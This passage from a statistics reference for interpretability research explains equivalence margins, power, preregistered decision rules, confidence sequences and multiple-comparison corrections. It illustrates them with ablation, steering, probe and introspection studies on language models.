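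With a stronger prior, the conclusion may come mostly from the prior. Suppose a researcher expects D to be close to zero and uses a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2 points. Combining this prior with the inconclusive data (−6 to 14) gives an HDI of about −3.1 to 4.2, which is inside the region. But the prior's 95% range, −3.9 to 3.9, was already inside the region. Also reporting the result under a flat prior would show how much the conclusion depends on the prior.

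Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues (2024), in *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, raise a different objection, that the HDI changes when researchers express the same quantity on another scale. For example, the HDIs for an odds ratio and its logarithm can cover different values, so the same data and prior can lead to acceptance on one scale and no decision on the other. An interval that cuts off 2.5% of the posterior at each end covers the same values on both scales.

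### The minimum detectable difference

Before running a study, researchers can work out how large the true D would have to be for them to have a good chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, this minimum detectable difference is about 2.8 standard errors. If the true D were 1.96 standard errors, half of all estimates would fall below that value, and their 95% intervals would include zero. For 80% of estimates to exceed 1.96 standard errors, the true D has to be 0.84 standard errors higher, for a total of 2.8.

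With 200 questions and a standard error of 3.64 points, the minimum detectable difference is about 10 points, twice the margin. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting 5 points takes about four times as many:

n = (2.8 × 51.5 / 5)² ≈ 830

These figures are higher when questions come in related groups and when results vary between control draws. As before, the table is based on a correlation of 0.3 within groups and a standard deviation of 5 points between random directions.

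| Design | Minimum detectable difference with 200 questions | Questions needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Independent questions, fixed control | 10.2 points | about 830 |
| Groups of four, fixed control | 14.1 points | about 1,580 |
| Independent questions, ten control draws | 11.1 points | about 3,900 |
| Independent questions, one control draw | 17.3 points | No number is enough |

With one draw, the minimum detectable difference cannot fall below 14 points, which is 2.8 times the standard deviation between directions. Detecting a 5-point difference requires at least eight draws, even with unlimited questions.

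The minimum detectable difference is useful for planning a study, but the interval is a better guide once the data are in. A non-significant result does not rule out every difference above the detectable minimum. If the estimate from the 200-question study had been 7 points, the interval would have run from −0.1 to 14.1. The result would not have been significant, but the interval would still have included differences well above 10 points.

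Significant results from underpowered studies also exaggerate the true difference. With 200 questions, an estimate has to exceed about 7 points to be significant, so every significant positive result would overestimate a true D of 5.

### When fifteen prompts are too few

Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, limited two negative claims because the study lacked statistical power. Jisun looked for directions linked to two parts of empathy, understanding what someone is going through and responding with warmth. Each direction was projected out at every layer and token position in three models, and a judge model rated the responses from 1 to 7. The control was the average result for five random directions on the same prompts.

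In Llama and Qwen, ablating the direction for understanding changed the rating for understanding by 0.00 and −0.03 points relative to the control. Each estimate comes from only 15 prompts. Jisun calculated that an experiment this small could detect only effects of about a point or more, and therefore claimed only that there was no large effect. That conclusion is reasonable. If one point is 2.8 standard errors, the 95% intervals extend about 0.7 points to either side of the estimates, so they exclude a change of one point but not a change of half a point.

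In Gemma, the same ablation lowered the rating by 0.53 points with 15 prompts. Jisun repeated it with 50 prompts, enough to detect an effect of about 0.16 points, and the drop shrank to 0.40 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.51). An effect of steering in Llama fell from 1.38 points with eight prompts to 0.62 with 50, and its new interval of −0.04 to 1.26 included zero. We would expect this shrinkage if researchers follow up the largest results from small samples.

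Jisun treats one point as the threshold of practical significance. By that standard, the Llama result is inconclusive, and the drop in Gemma is detectable but negligible. But on a separate classifier that scores empathy from 0 to 2, the Gemma ablation lowered the understanding score by 0.20, about the same as the usual gap between Gemma's responses to emotional and neutral prompts. The ablation's effect therefore looks large relative to the model's normal range even though it looks small on the judge's scale, so a margin chosen for one outcome may not suit another.

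### An equivalence result that failed after grouping

Whether a study shows equivalence can depend on the unit of analysis. Besides the training experiment on protection, Nadaf ran a "separability probe" to test whether editing the finished model's weights could reduce its general tendency towards misalignment while leaving intact its ability to portray a bad character on request. Nadaf found a direction for the tendency and another for the ability, removed the first direction's component along the second, and projected the remainder out of the weights.

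The outcome, selectivity, was the drop in a misalignment score minus the drop in a score for portraying bad characters, so it is a difference between two tasks rather than D. The misalignment score fell by 0.233 nats and the character score by 0.460 nats, giving a selectivity of −0.23, with a 95% interval of −0.84 to 0.35. A matched random direction gave a selectivity of −0.12.

Nadaf had fixed a margin of 0.4 standard deviations in advance. The interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139 standard deviations, so it fit within the margin even at 95%, and the study appeared to show equivalence. But that calculation treated 195 rows of misalignment data and 120 rows of character data as independent. The misalignment rows came from only 75 distinct prompts, each with two or three alternative answers, and the character rows came from 24 items, each in five framings. With prompts as the unit, selectivity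 was −0.30 and the interval extended beyond the margin.

The loss of power explains much of the change. Nadaf reports a minimum detectable effect of 0.335 standard deviations for the rows. For two independent groups of 75 and 24, the 2.8 rule gives about 0.66, well above the margin of 0.4. Nadaf therefore describes the result as a failure to reject zero and gives no equivalence bound. In the table of readings, the result moved from equivalent to inconclusive.

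The equivalence margin was also wide. Comparing the intervals in nats and in standard deviations implies that the margin of 0.4 standard deviations was about 1 nat, more than four times the drop in the misalignment score. Even if the equivalence result had held after grouping, the selectivity could still have been several times as large as that drop.

### When a trivial difference excludes zero

Very large samples create the opposite problem. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of language models and asked the models whether their computation had changed. The study compared these runs with sham runs, in which nothing had changed. This comparison is not a D with a matched control, but the statistical issue is the same.

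Ferrara measured discrimination across 11,216 pairs of runs from two models using d′, which compares how often a model reports a change after a real intervention and after a sham, and is zero when the two rates are equal. The estimate was 0.0039, with a 95% interval of 0.0017 to 0.0062, which excludes zero. The AUROC, which is the chance that a real intervention gets a higher detection score than a sham, was about 0.5007. Guessing would give 0.5.

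Ferrara calculated the tightest margin the data would support, rather than choosing a margin and testing against it. They bounded the advantage over guessing below 0.11 percentage points at the 5% level, and below 0.15 points at p < 0.0001. Readers can compare these bounds with whatever margin they consider important. Ferrara judges that no monitoring system could use such a weak signal.

The estimate also depended heavily on how Ferrara scored answers the software could not parse. The main analysis dropped any pair with such an answer. Counting those answers as no evidence of a change moved d′ from +0.0039 to −0.1217, a shift more than 50 times the distance from the estimate to either end of its interval. This could happen if real interventions produced more unparseable answers than shams did, because each one would lower the apparent detection rate. The interval and the equivalence bound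 both allow for variation between prompts but not for the choice of scoring rule. If the AUROC moved in proportion to d′, recoding would put it about 2 percentage points below chance, far outside the bound of 0.15. The bound therefore holds only for answers the software could parse.

### Could the measure have registered a difference?

Equivalence tests and power calculations deal with random variation. They assume that the outcome measure would respond if the intervention had an effect. A measure that barely responds to anything can produce a narrow interval around zero even when the intervention has an effect.

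In Jisun's study, adding the direction for understanding left the classifier's score for understanding flat in every model. Jisun then gave the classifier 16 pairs of responses written to be equally warm, in which only one response showed a specific understanding of the person's situation. The classifier did not reliably tell the two responses in a pair apart (p = 0.16). In another check, it never predicted the middle of its three levels in 617 test items. Jisun therefore calls the effect of this steering "unmeasurable" rather than absent.

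Ferrara ran a check of this kind and got the opposite result. A model trained to report the interventions identified all 100 real ones and all 100 shams under the same scoring procedure, so the measure can detect the ability when a model has it. But an intervention that leaves one outcome unchanged can still affect another. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, answered that nothing had changed whether or not there had been an intervention. Its confidence in that answer, however, was lower after real interventions and separated them from shams with an AUROC of 0.647.

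## Which decision rule should be fixed before the data are seen?

Nadaf's equivalence result held when rows were the unit of analysis but failed when prompts were. Ferrara's estimate changed sign depending on how unparseable answers were treated. In both studies, only the analysis differed. Researchers who make such choices after seeing the results may choose the ones that favour their claim, even without meaning to mislead. Their 95% intervals then cover the true value less than 95% of the time, because the calculation assumes they would have made the same choices whatever the data showed.

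To prevent this, researchers can write a decision rule before they know the results. Preregistration means recording that rule and the rest of the analysis plan in advance, preferably with a public date. Many studies don't have even a partial plan. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found that none came with a margin declared in advance.

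### What the rule has to fix

The rule has to settle every choice that could change the verdict. The table shows a possible plan for a new version of the geography study.

| Choice | Plan | What an open choice allows |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Share of correct answers | Switching to log-probabilities if accuracy shows no difference |
| Control family and number of draws | 40 random directions, matched on off-target KL | Reporting only the family that the target beats |
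| Unit of analysis | The question, with only one question about each place | Counting related questions as independent |
| Sample size | 470 questions | Choosing a size that suits the result |
| Confidence level | 95% for every interval | Switching to 90% when the 95% interval misses the margin |
| Margin | 5 points | Setting it just below the end of the interval |
| Exclusions | None; an unreadable answer counts as wrong | Dropping answers that hurt the claim |
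| Stopping | No analysis before all 470 questions are complete | Stopping at a favourable moment |
| Wording | One sentence for each possible result | Presenting an inconclusive result as support |

The plan should also fix the strength of the intervention. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) compared a small image classifier with a simplified version of it while swapping parts of their internal states between images. The two gave the same answer in 99% of trials when each part had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%. A researcher who chose the strength after seeing these results could have called the simplified version either faithful or unfaithful.

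### A model rule for specific damage

For this study, the rule permits a claim of specific damage only if three conditions hold:

1. The lower end of the target effect's 95% interval is above zero.
2. The lower end of D's 95% interval is above 5 points.
3. At least 38 of the 40 control directions have an off-target KL within 10% of the target's.

The first condition excludes cases where D is positive only because the control raised accuracy. The second requires a difference large enough to matter. The third ensures that the controls disturbed the model about as much as the target did. Researchers should check this third condition before they score any geography answers, so that they cannot use a poor match as an excuse to discard an unwelcome result. Luo and colleagues worked in this order, choosing the strength of each direction on unrelated prompts and recording the directions before they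 looked at any effect on the behaviour.

The sample size follows from the second condition. Suppose the researchers expect a true D of 12 points, as in the original study. The lower end of the interval has to exceed 5, so the distance to detect is 7 points. For an 80% chance of success, the standard error must be 7/2.8 = 2.5 points. With a standard deviation of 51.5 points between questions and 5 points between control draws,

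51.5²/n + 5²/40 = 2.5²

which gives n ≈ 470. Showing only that D is above zero would take about 150 questions, so the margin triples the size of the study. If the true D were 6, the distance would be a single point, and with 40 draws no number of questions would be enough.

The rule also needs a sentence for every other result. In the table below, the first row that applies gives the verdict.

| Result | Sentence to write |
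|---|---|
| The controls fail the matching check | The study gives no verdict on specificity. |
| D's interval lies between −5 and 5 | The damage differs from that of the average control by less than 5 points. |
| The target effect's lower end is zero or below | The study did not establish that the ablation does damage. |
| D's lower end is above 5 | The ablation does specific damage of at least 5 points. |
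| D's lower end is above 0 | The ablation does more damage than the average control, but the study did not establish a difference of 5 points. |
| D's upper end is below 0 | The average control does more damage than the ablation. |
| Anything else | The study is inconclusive about specificity. |

The original interval of 4.9 to 19.1 would fall in the fifth row if its control had passed the matching check. The same rule works for specific protection.

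All these sentences are about the average control. A claim that few controls do as much damage as the target would need a fourth condition, such as a rank-based p-value below 0.025. Forty draws are just enough to get a p-value that low.

### Why every condition has to hold

Testing several conditions usually requires a correction, because each test is another chance of a false positive. If a rule accepted a claim when any of three independent tests with a 2.5% false positive rate each succeeded, it would accept about 7% of claims for which all three conditions were false.

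A rule that requires every condition to be met needs no such correction. Suppose the true D is 3 points, so the claim that it is at least 5 is false. The researchers could make the claim only if the lower end of their interval for D were above 5, which happens in at most 2.5% of studies. Requiring the other conditions too cannot raise that rate. The same argument applies if the false condition is the one on the target effect, and it holds for any number of conditions.

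Statisticians call this an intersection-union test because the claim is true only where all the conditions hold (the intersection) and false wherever at least one fails (the union). The two one-sided tests for equivalence are an example. Researchers still need to correct for multiple comparisons when they test many candidate directions and report the best one.

An intersection-union test cannot have more power than its weakest condition, and it usually has less. If six independent conditions each have an 80% chance of success, all six will succeed in only 26% of studies. The loss of power is smaller when the tests tend to succeed together, as they should in the model rule, because both intervals use the target's scores.

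It is larger when the tests tend to fail in different studies. Singh plans equivalence studies with the formula

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √p / m)²

where p is the share of items that only one of the two models gets right and m is the margin. For two compressed versions of one model that differed on 17.66% of items, the formula gives 2,730 items at a margin of 2 points. Singh describes this as 80% power when the true difference is zero, but 80% is the chance of success for each one-sided test. One test fails when the estimate is too high and the other when it is too low, so the two failures never coincide. Together they block equivalence in 40% of studies, which leaves a power of 60%. For 80%, we have to replace 0.842 with 1.282, which raises the requirement to about 3,780 items.

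### A strict rule in practice

Luo and colleagues fixed a rule with six conditions for their anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B. The vector had to beat each of three control families on the average effect over 128 items and on the seventh-smallest effect, which is close to the 5th percentile and reflects the items on which the vector works worst. All six comparisons had to be significant at the 1% level after Holm's correction.

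The vector failed four of the six conditions. One compared its average effect with that of the sign-randomised directions. The other three compared the seventh-smallest effect, which was −1.5 for the vector, so it moved the score substantially the wrong way on at least seven items. It failed these three by a wide margin, with corrected p-values from 0.79 to 0.97. Part of the reason may be that a control with little effect on any item doesn't move any item far in the wrong direction.

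The first run used 100 draws per family, too few to reach the 1% level after the correction. The correction was stricter than necessary, because the vector had to beat all three families. Without it, the smallest possible p-value would have been 1/101, or 0.0099, just below the 1% level. In the final run, with 320 draws, the correction did not change the verdict.

Failing a decision rule is informative only if an intervention with a real effect could have passed it. Luo and colleagues tested this for the comparisons of average effects, using artificial directions of known strength. Under a somewhat different criterion, a direction with an average effect of 4.27 beat all three families, but one with an effect of 3.94 did not. The real vector's effect of 4.23 was therefore close to the limit of what these comparisons could detect. Luo and colleagues did not measure the power of the comparisons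 for the worst-affected items. They describe the overall result as a failure to establish specificity, not as evidence against it.

Later positive controls tested the rule on cases it should pass. The clearest was a vector that makes a model continue English text in French. A second behaviour, detoxification, served as a comparison. The new rule kept the six-part structure but used 512 items, 999 draws per family and balanced signs in the sign-randomised family. Its low-end measure was now the 26th-smallest effect.

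| Model | Behaviour | Average effect | 26th-smallest effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | French | 12.5 | 7.17 | Pass |
| Qwen3-14B | Detoxification | 1.12 | −0.285 | Non-pass |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | French | 1.23 | 0.534 | Pass |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Detoxification | 2.65 | 0.611 | Pass |

A rule of this kind can therefore be passed, and was passed in two different models. The original rule used a quarter as many items, so the results don't show how likely it was to detect a real effect. The three passes also depend on the assumption behind sign-randomised controls, and none of them held in a check that allowed a modest departure from that assumption.

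### The same vector on new data

Luo and colleagues also fixed rules for two tests on new data. On 1,024 items based on factual claims, Qwen's average score still rose by 0.37 (99% lower bound 0.32), but its accuracy did not detectably improve. DeepSeek did not pass on either measure, and Gemma 3 27B's score fell by 0.13. No model passed the complete specificity rule.

In the other test, each of 64 facts appeared in two prompts, one from a user who was wrong about it and one from a user who was right. A vector against sycophancy should make the model correct the first user without contradicting the second. Luo and colleagues tested two models on two scores and allowed a drop of at most 0.10 for users who were right. Scores for users who were wrong improved in all four combinations, so a study that measured only that outcome would have reported success in all four. But in three of them, the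 score for users who were right fell by 0.13 to 0.29. We would expect this pattern from a vector that makes the model oppose the user regardless of the facts. The exception was Qwen on one of the scores, but its accuracy for users who were wrong did not improve. None of the four combinations passed the specificity conditions.

Three people then rated the models' free-form answers. This time DeepSeek met both requirements and Qwen did not. A researcher who chose the outcome after seeing the results could have reported success in either model.

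### One failure is enough

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, applied the same logic to a probe. A Gemma model chose between two routes in small graph puzzles, and the probe was meant to identify a stop on the route the model did not take. The score was the share of puzzle pairs in which the probe was right on both puzzles. Guessing among six stops would score about 2.8%. The hypothesis counted as "met" only if the probe beat each of four simpler methods, with the lower end of every 95% interval above zero. Sion also fixed a separate verdict, "insufficient", for samples with fewer than 180 pairs or fewer than 100 families of related puzzles.

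The sample was large enough, with 293 pairs from 200 families. The probe was right in 2.0% of pairs. It beat one method, which was never right, by 2.0 points (95% interval 0.7 to 3.8). It did about as well as two others and 17.4 points worse than a method that used features of the text and the model's own choice. The probe failed three of the four comparisons, and one failure would have been enough for "not met". If Sion had used only the first comparison, it would have reported a success for a probe that did no better than guessing.

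Sion later found that the same probe could not reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt, so "not met" did not show that the activations lacked the information. In a follow-up experiment, an improved probe first had to identify a known label with at least 80% accuracy. It scored 39.9%, so Sion classified the chance-level result on the untaken route as inconclusive. With more data and a different layer, the probe scored 88.6% on the known label and 52.1% on the untaken route, where chance was 50% (p = 0.18). This negative result was more informative because the probe had passed a test of its sensitivity.

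A rule fixed in advance can still be wrong. Sion's first plan for the follow-up assumed that chance would produce two right answers in 25% of pairs. Sion tested the rule on simulated data that had no real signal but in which the probe's two guesses in a pair were always opposite. Chance produced two right answers in 50% of those pairs, so the result counted as a success every time. Sion found the error and changed the rule before collecting the data. Running a planned rule on simulated data with a true D of zero is an easy way to find such mistakes.

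### Verdicts between yes and no

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) fixed four verdicts for an intervention very similar to the ones in this reference. Merin replaced the part of a model's activations that carried a candidate value with the same part from another problem, then counted how often the answer changed to match. The control replaced a random subspace, so D is the difference between the two rates.

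- USED: D is at least 10 points and its interval is above zero.
- NOT-USED: the upper end of the interval is below 2 points.
- UNCLEAR: the result falls between these limits.
- UNSCORABLE: the model's accuracy is too low or a positive control fails.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was given a city and had to name the capital of its country without naming the country. Replacing the country's representation at an early position gave a D of 79 points, so the verdict was USED. At the last token, a probe could still read the country with at least 92% accuracy in the later layers, but replacing the representation there changed nothing, so the verdict was NOT-USED. In another model, replacing the part of the activations that carried an unwritten intermediate sum changed the answer in 4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement. Merin left that case unresolved because the difference was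 too large for NOT-USED and too small for USED.

USED requires an estimate of 10 points, whereas the model rule for geography requires the lower end of the interval to exceed the margin. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows that this difference can change the verdict. The study tested whether models obey an instruction to decline a question when their chance of being right is below a stated threshold. One measure was how many more correct answers the models declined than they would have if they had followed their own self-assessments. The estimate was 0.068 (95% interval 0.012 to 0.122), which was a "clear yes" under a rule that required only the estimate to reach 0.05. Before grading the answers, Moon added a stricter rule that required the lower end to reach 0.05 as well, and under that rule the result was "in between".

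Moon's bands also separate a detectable effect from a meaningful one. Another measure, a difference-in-differences, is 1 for a model that follows the stated threshold exactly and 0 for one that ignores it. The models averaged 0.037 (0.034 to 0.039). This is significantly above zero, but Moon had defined an interval with an upper end below 0.10 as a "clear no".

### Looking at the data before the end

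Researchers often check an experiment while it is running, for example to save computing time. If they use the ordinary 5% test at every check, they will get false positives more than 5% of the time. If the true D is zero and they test it after each fifth of the data, stopping at the first significant result, about 14% of studies will produce a false positive. This is lower than the 23% expected from five independent tests because each test reuses the earlier data. The rate keeps rising with more checks, and approaches 100% if they can keep adding data and testing indefinitely.

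Researchers who fix the number of looks at the data in advance can divide the allowed false positive rate among those looks. Using a 99% interval at each of five looks keeps the total chance of a false positive at or below 5%, but the estimate must then be more than 2.58 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96, for the interval to exclude zero.

Asiaee adapts a more flexible method, the confidence sequence, to interpretability experiments. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so researchers can check the results as often as they like and stop whenever they want.

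The simpler of Asiaee's two versions starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the scores. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, it gives an interval that extends

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

to either side of the average, where δ is the permitted error, here 0.05. This covers only one look. To cover every possible look, the method replaces δ with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) at sample size n. The sum of 1/n² over all sample sizes is π²/6, so the errors add up to δ.

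That protection makes the interval much wider. In the geography study, the difference on one question can range from −1 to 1, which doubles the interval's width compared with a score between 0 and 1. After 200 questions, the interval would extend 38 points to either side of the estimate, compared with 7 for the ordinary interval. If the estimate stayed at 12 points, the researchers would need about 2,800 questions to exclude zero.

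Asiaee's other version is usually narrower because it takes account of how much the scores vary. For each candidate value m of the true mean, a hypothetical gambler starts with £1 and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. The gambler chooses a stake λ using only earlier scores, and the next score multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(score − m). If m is the true mean, the game is fair, so the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The interval therefore excludes every value of m for which the capital has reached £20. When the scores vary little, the capital reaches £20 sooner for wrong values of m, so the interval narrows quickly.

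The choice between these methods can change the conclusion. Asiaee compared two simplified versions of the image classifier on the same images and swaps, subtracting one version's score from the other's on each trial. One version had half the units of a hidden layer removed at random, and the other had units merged using a learned formula. The average difference was −0.033. The Hoeffding interval, from −0.100 to 0.034, included zero, but the betting interval, from −0.049 to −0.017, did not. Both intervals are valid, so researchers have to name the method before they see the results.

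Asiaee also tested how much of GPT-2 small's original behaviour returned after restoring 13 attention heads from an undisturbed run. The betting method needed 102 samples to establish a recovery of at least 90%, while the Hoeffding method needed 1,875. In a separate check with 500 simulated runs per setting, Asiaee looked at the results after every 10 samples and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. Asiaee reports that coverage never fell below the nominal level.

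Both methods need scores with known upper and lower limits, so researchers must clip raw log-probabilities first. The samples must also be independent, so a group of related prompts counts as one sample. As with ordinary intervals, a result from a single random control direction applies only to that direction, so researchers should draw a new one for each trial. Confidence sequences do not correct for changes to the outcome measure or the exclusions made after seeing the data.

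### Objections to preregistration

Any cut-off is arbitrary. The lower end of the interval for the original geography result is 4.9, which misses the margin by a tenth of a point, and the evidence would have been almost the same at 5.1. This is a good reason to publish the interval next to the verdict. But researchers who don't fix a threshold in advance usually still apply one, and they choose it after they know which side of it their result falls on.

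Simulations can make a threshold less arbitrary. For one test, Merin needed a threshold for how closely a value inside the model follows the operation in a question, such as addition or subtraction. Merin simulated 420 sets of activations that only mixed the inputs. The highest ratio among them was 0.19, so Merin multiplied it by 1.5 and rounded up to 0.30. None of 420 new simulations reached that threshold, but one of 270 simulations in a later setting passed the test. The factor of 1.5 is still a judgement, but simulations can measure its consequences.

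A fixed plan still allows exploration, because it restricts only the claims it covers. Exploration matters in a field where researchers often do not know in advance what they will find. Luo and colleagues discovered the overlap between their sign-randomised controls and the target after the main analysis, reported it as a later finding, and left the verdict unchanged. Merin found that an early version of the test failed a positive control, explored why, and designed a replacement. The replacement passed two new controls before Merin applied it to the main question.

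The objection is stronger when the plan turns out to be bad. Sion already had poor results from the probe on development data but still had to run it on the reserved test set, which could then no longer be used to test a better probe. A pilot study with a positive control reduces this risk, as long as the pilot data are excluded from the final result.

Outsiders often cannot check the record, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Many researchers keep their plan private and publish a hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters the text. A matching hash shows that the plan has not changed since they recorded it, but not that they recorded it before seeing the data. Moon acknowledges this limit. Its only record with an external timestamp was made just before grading, when some of the model outputs already existed. Sion likewise describes the seal on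 the test data as a procedural safeguard that an administrator could have bypassed.

A public registry shows when a plan was registered, and publishing the results for each item lets others apply the rule themselves. Singh published item-level results and dated amendments to the plan, whereas none of the 16 claims in the audit came with item-level results for the tasks it relied on. But a timestamp can't rule out that researchers could have run the experiment in secret, registered a plan that fit the result, and then appeared to carry it out. A stronger safeguard is for someone else to hold the test questions until the plan is public, or to apply the same rule to new questions.

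## How much can a single positive result support?

A study can follow its decision rule exactly and still find specificity where there is none, or overestimate it. The original geography study estimated D at 12 points, with an interval of 4.9 to 19.1. How much we should trust that result depends partly on facts the interval doesn't reflect, such as how many other layers or directions the researchers tried first.

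### The best of twenty layers

Suppose researchers ablate a direction at each of 20 layers and compute a 95% interval for D each time. If the true D is zero at every layer, each interval has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above zero. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one interval lies entirely above zero is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Results from neighbouring layers tend to be correlated, which lowers this chance somewhat. Trying several strengths, outcomes or control families raises the chance, just as trying more layers does.

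The estimate at the best layer is also too large. With a standard error of 3.64 points, the highest of 20 independent estimates will average 6.8 points even if every true D is zero.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 20 tests, each interval must be a 99.75% interval, which extends 3.02 standard errors to either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. If the geography result were the best of 20, its interval would widen to 1.0 to 23.0 points and still exclude zero. Multiplying the p-value by 20 is equivalent, and raises it from about 0.001 to 0.02. The correction is valid no matter how the tests are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary when the correlation is strong.

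Holm's correction gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni's and loses less power. With 20 tests, it multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19 and so on, stopping at the first result that is not below 0.05. If the two smallest p-values are 0.001 and 0.0026, the second becomes 0.052 under Bonferroni and 0.049 under Holm, so it is significant only under Holm.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* shows how a correction can change the reading of an interval. The study steered an OLMo model towards or away from social events at six strengths, with 100 stories per condition. At strength 4, steering towards social events raised their share by 5.85 percentage points (95% interval 0.84 to 10.95), and steering away lowered it by 5.62 (0.68 to 10.47). Both intervals exclude zero, but both p-values were 0.0549 after Holm's correction for the two comparisons, so the smaller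 p-value must have been about 0.027 before correction.

That correction covered only the two directions at one strength. Across all 12 comparisons, a Bonferroni correction would raise the p-value of 0.027 to about 0.33. The effects at strengths 16 and 32 had corrected p-values below 0.001, so they would remain significant under this stricter correction.

These figures are changes from no steering. Relative to the study's single random direction, steering towards social events at strength 4 had an effect of 8.60 points (corrected p = 0.0016), while steering away had an effect of only 2.86 points (p = 0.27). The random direction itself lowered the share by nearly 3 points. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't account for this, because every comparison at a given strength uses the same random direction.

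A test corrected for multiple comparisons also needs enough resamples, just as Luo and colleagues needed enough control draws. One secondary analysis in the narrative study used only 10,000 resamples for 1,300 tests, so no result could have been significant after correction.

### Choosing on one dataset and testing on another

Instead of correcting for the search, researchers can pick the best layer on one set of questions and estimate D on another. Because the second set played no part in the choice, the search doesn't inflate the estimate, and an ordinary 95% interval is valid. If the geography researchers split their 200 questions in half, the interval would extend about 10.1 points to either side, slightly less than the 11.0 points of the Bonferroni interval on all 200. However, they would be more likely to pick the wrong layer, because they would be choosing it with only 100 questions.

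In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this approach on questions that Qwen3-32B answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after a rewording. They measured how one component's output at the last token differed between the original question and the rewording. They then added that difference back while the model processed the rewording, and subtracted it while the model processed the original. Their score measures how much these two changes shift the model's preference for the right answer in the expected directions, minus the effect of random changes of the same size.

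One study chose among four components on one set of questions and tested the choice on other questions, separately for three kinds of rewording. After a Bonferroni correction for the three tests, every confidence interval included zero.

Hu and colleagues looked back at the selection data and found that one component had an average score of 0.05 across all rewordings but 1.18 across the 11 that had caused a wrong answer, before subtracting any control effect. This suggested the narrower claim that the intervention helps when a rewording has caused an error. They could not test this claim on the same data that had suggested it, so they fixed a new rule and collected rewordings of 250 new questions. The intervention corrected 13 of the 27 errors in the new data, while 108 random changes corrected none. The average effect over all rewordings was again unclear.

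The new result is less precise than "0 of 108" might suggest. The 108 attempts are four random changes for each of 27 errors, and those errors come from only 21 questions. No kind of rewording produced errors on more than 11 questions, which is below the minimum of 20 that Hu and colleagues had set for a firm interpretation.

### Why significant estimates are too large

Selection still affects the estimate when researchers test only one direction but report or follow up the result only if it is significant. Suppose the true D is 4 points and the standard error is 3.64. An estimate must exceed 7.1 points for its interval to lie above zero, which happens in about 19% of studies. The average estimate in those studies is 9.2 points, more than twice the true value.

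Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the exaggeration ratio. They also calculate the Type S (sign) error rate, the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. The table below applies the exaggeration ratio to the geography design.

| True D | Studies with an interval above zero | Average estimate in those studies | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
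| 0 | 2.5% | 8.5 | – |
| 2 | 8% | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 19% | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 49% | 10.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 78% | 11.4 | 1.1 |

The average significant estimate barely depends on the true D until the true D is large. So if we only hear about significant results, an estimate of 9 points is weak evidence about whether the true difference is 2 points or 7. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and that wrong signs become common only below about 10%.

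Their main example has almost the same precision as the geography study. A survey of 2,972 people found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Earlier research on sex ratios at birth made a true difference above 1 point very unlikely. If the true difference were 1 point, a statistically significant estimate from this design would overstate its size by a factor of eight on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

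This calculation requires a plausible value for the true effect from outside the study, because the study's own estimate may be exaggerated. For a new kind of intervention, there may be no earlier results, and researchers can only repeat the calculation for a range of values.

One effect in the narrative study's pilot was probably exaggerated. With 30 stories per condition, steering towards social events at strength 4 had an effect of 12.31 points, which was significant after correction for the two directions. With 100 stories, the effect was 5.85 points. The larger sample reused the pilot's 30 random seeds, which determine how the model samples its words. If those seeds produced the same stories again, the average effect on the 70 new ones was about 3.1 points. The effects at strength 16 did not consistently shrink. The effect of steering away fell from 26.3 to 24.4 points, while the effect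 of steering towards rose from 12.8 to 17.1.

Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, criticises these measures. He considers the Type S error incoherent and would rather teach researchers to calculate the smallest estimate that would be statistically significant in their study, which is 7.1 points in the geography design. In a reply published with the post, Gelman still recommends using both measures regularly. Lakens and Gelman agree that selecting significant results from small studies inflates estimates, so the choice of measure matters little here.

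Gelman also notes that multiple comparisons are less of a concern in multilevel models, which analyse all the comparisons together. Such a model estimates how much the true D varies between layers and pulls each estimate towards the average. If true differences are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, an estimate of 12 points shrinks to 4.9, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 9.4. This addresses both the search across layers and the exaggerated estimate, but the amount of shrinkage depends on how well the true variation between layers can be estimated from the data.

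### How many candidates are truly specific?

A 2.5% false positive rate means that, on average, 2.5% of directions with a true D of zero will test positive, not that 2.5% of positive results are false. Suppose researchers test 100 candidate directions, of which 10 are truly specific and 90 have a true D of zero. On average, 2.25 of the 90 will produce an interval above zero. How many of the other 10 do so depends on power.

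| Power | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 2.25 | 22% |
| 19% | 1.9 | 2.25 | 54% |

Low power weakens positive results as well as negative ones, because it reduces the number of true positives but not the number of false positives.

These shares are averages over all positive results, and results near the threshold are much less reliable than those well above it. Suppose every specific direction has a true D of 10.2 points, which the geography design detects 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a positive result is then false about 65% of the time if its interval only just excludes zero, and about 4% of the time if its estimate is 12 points.

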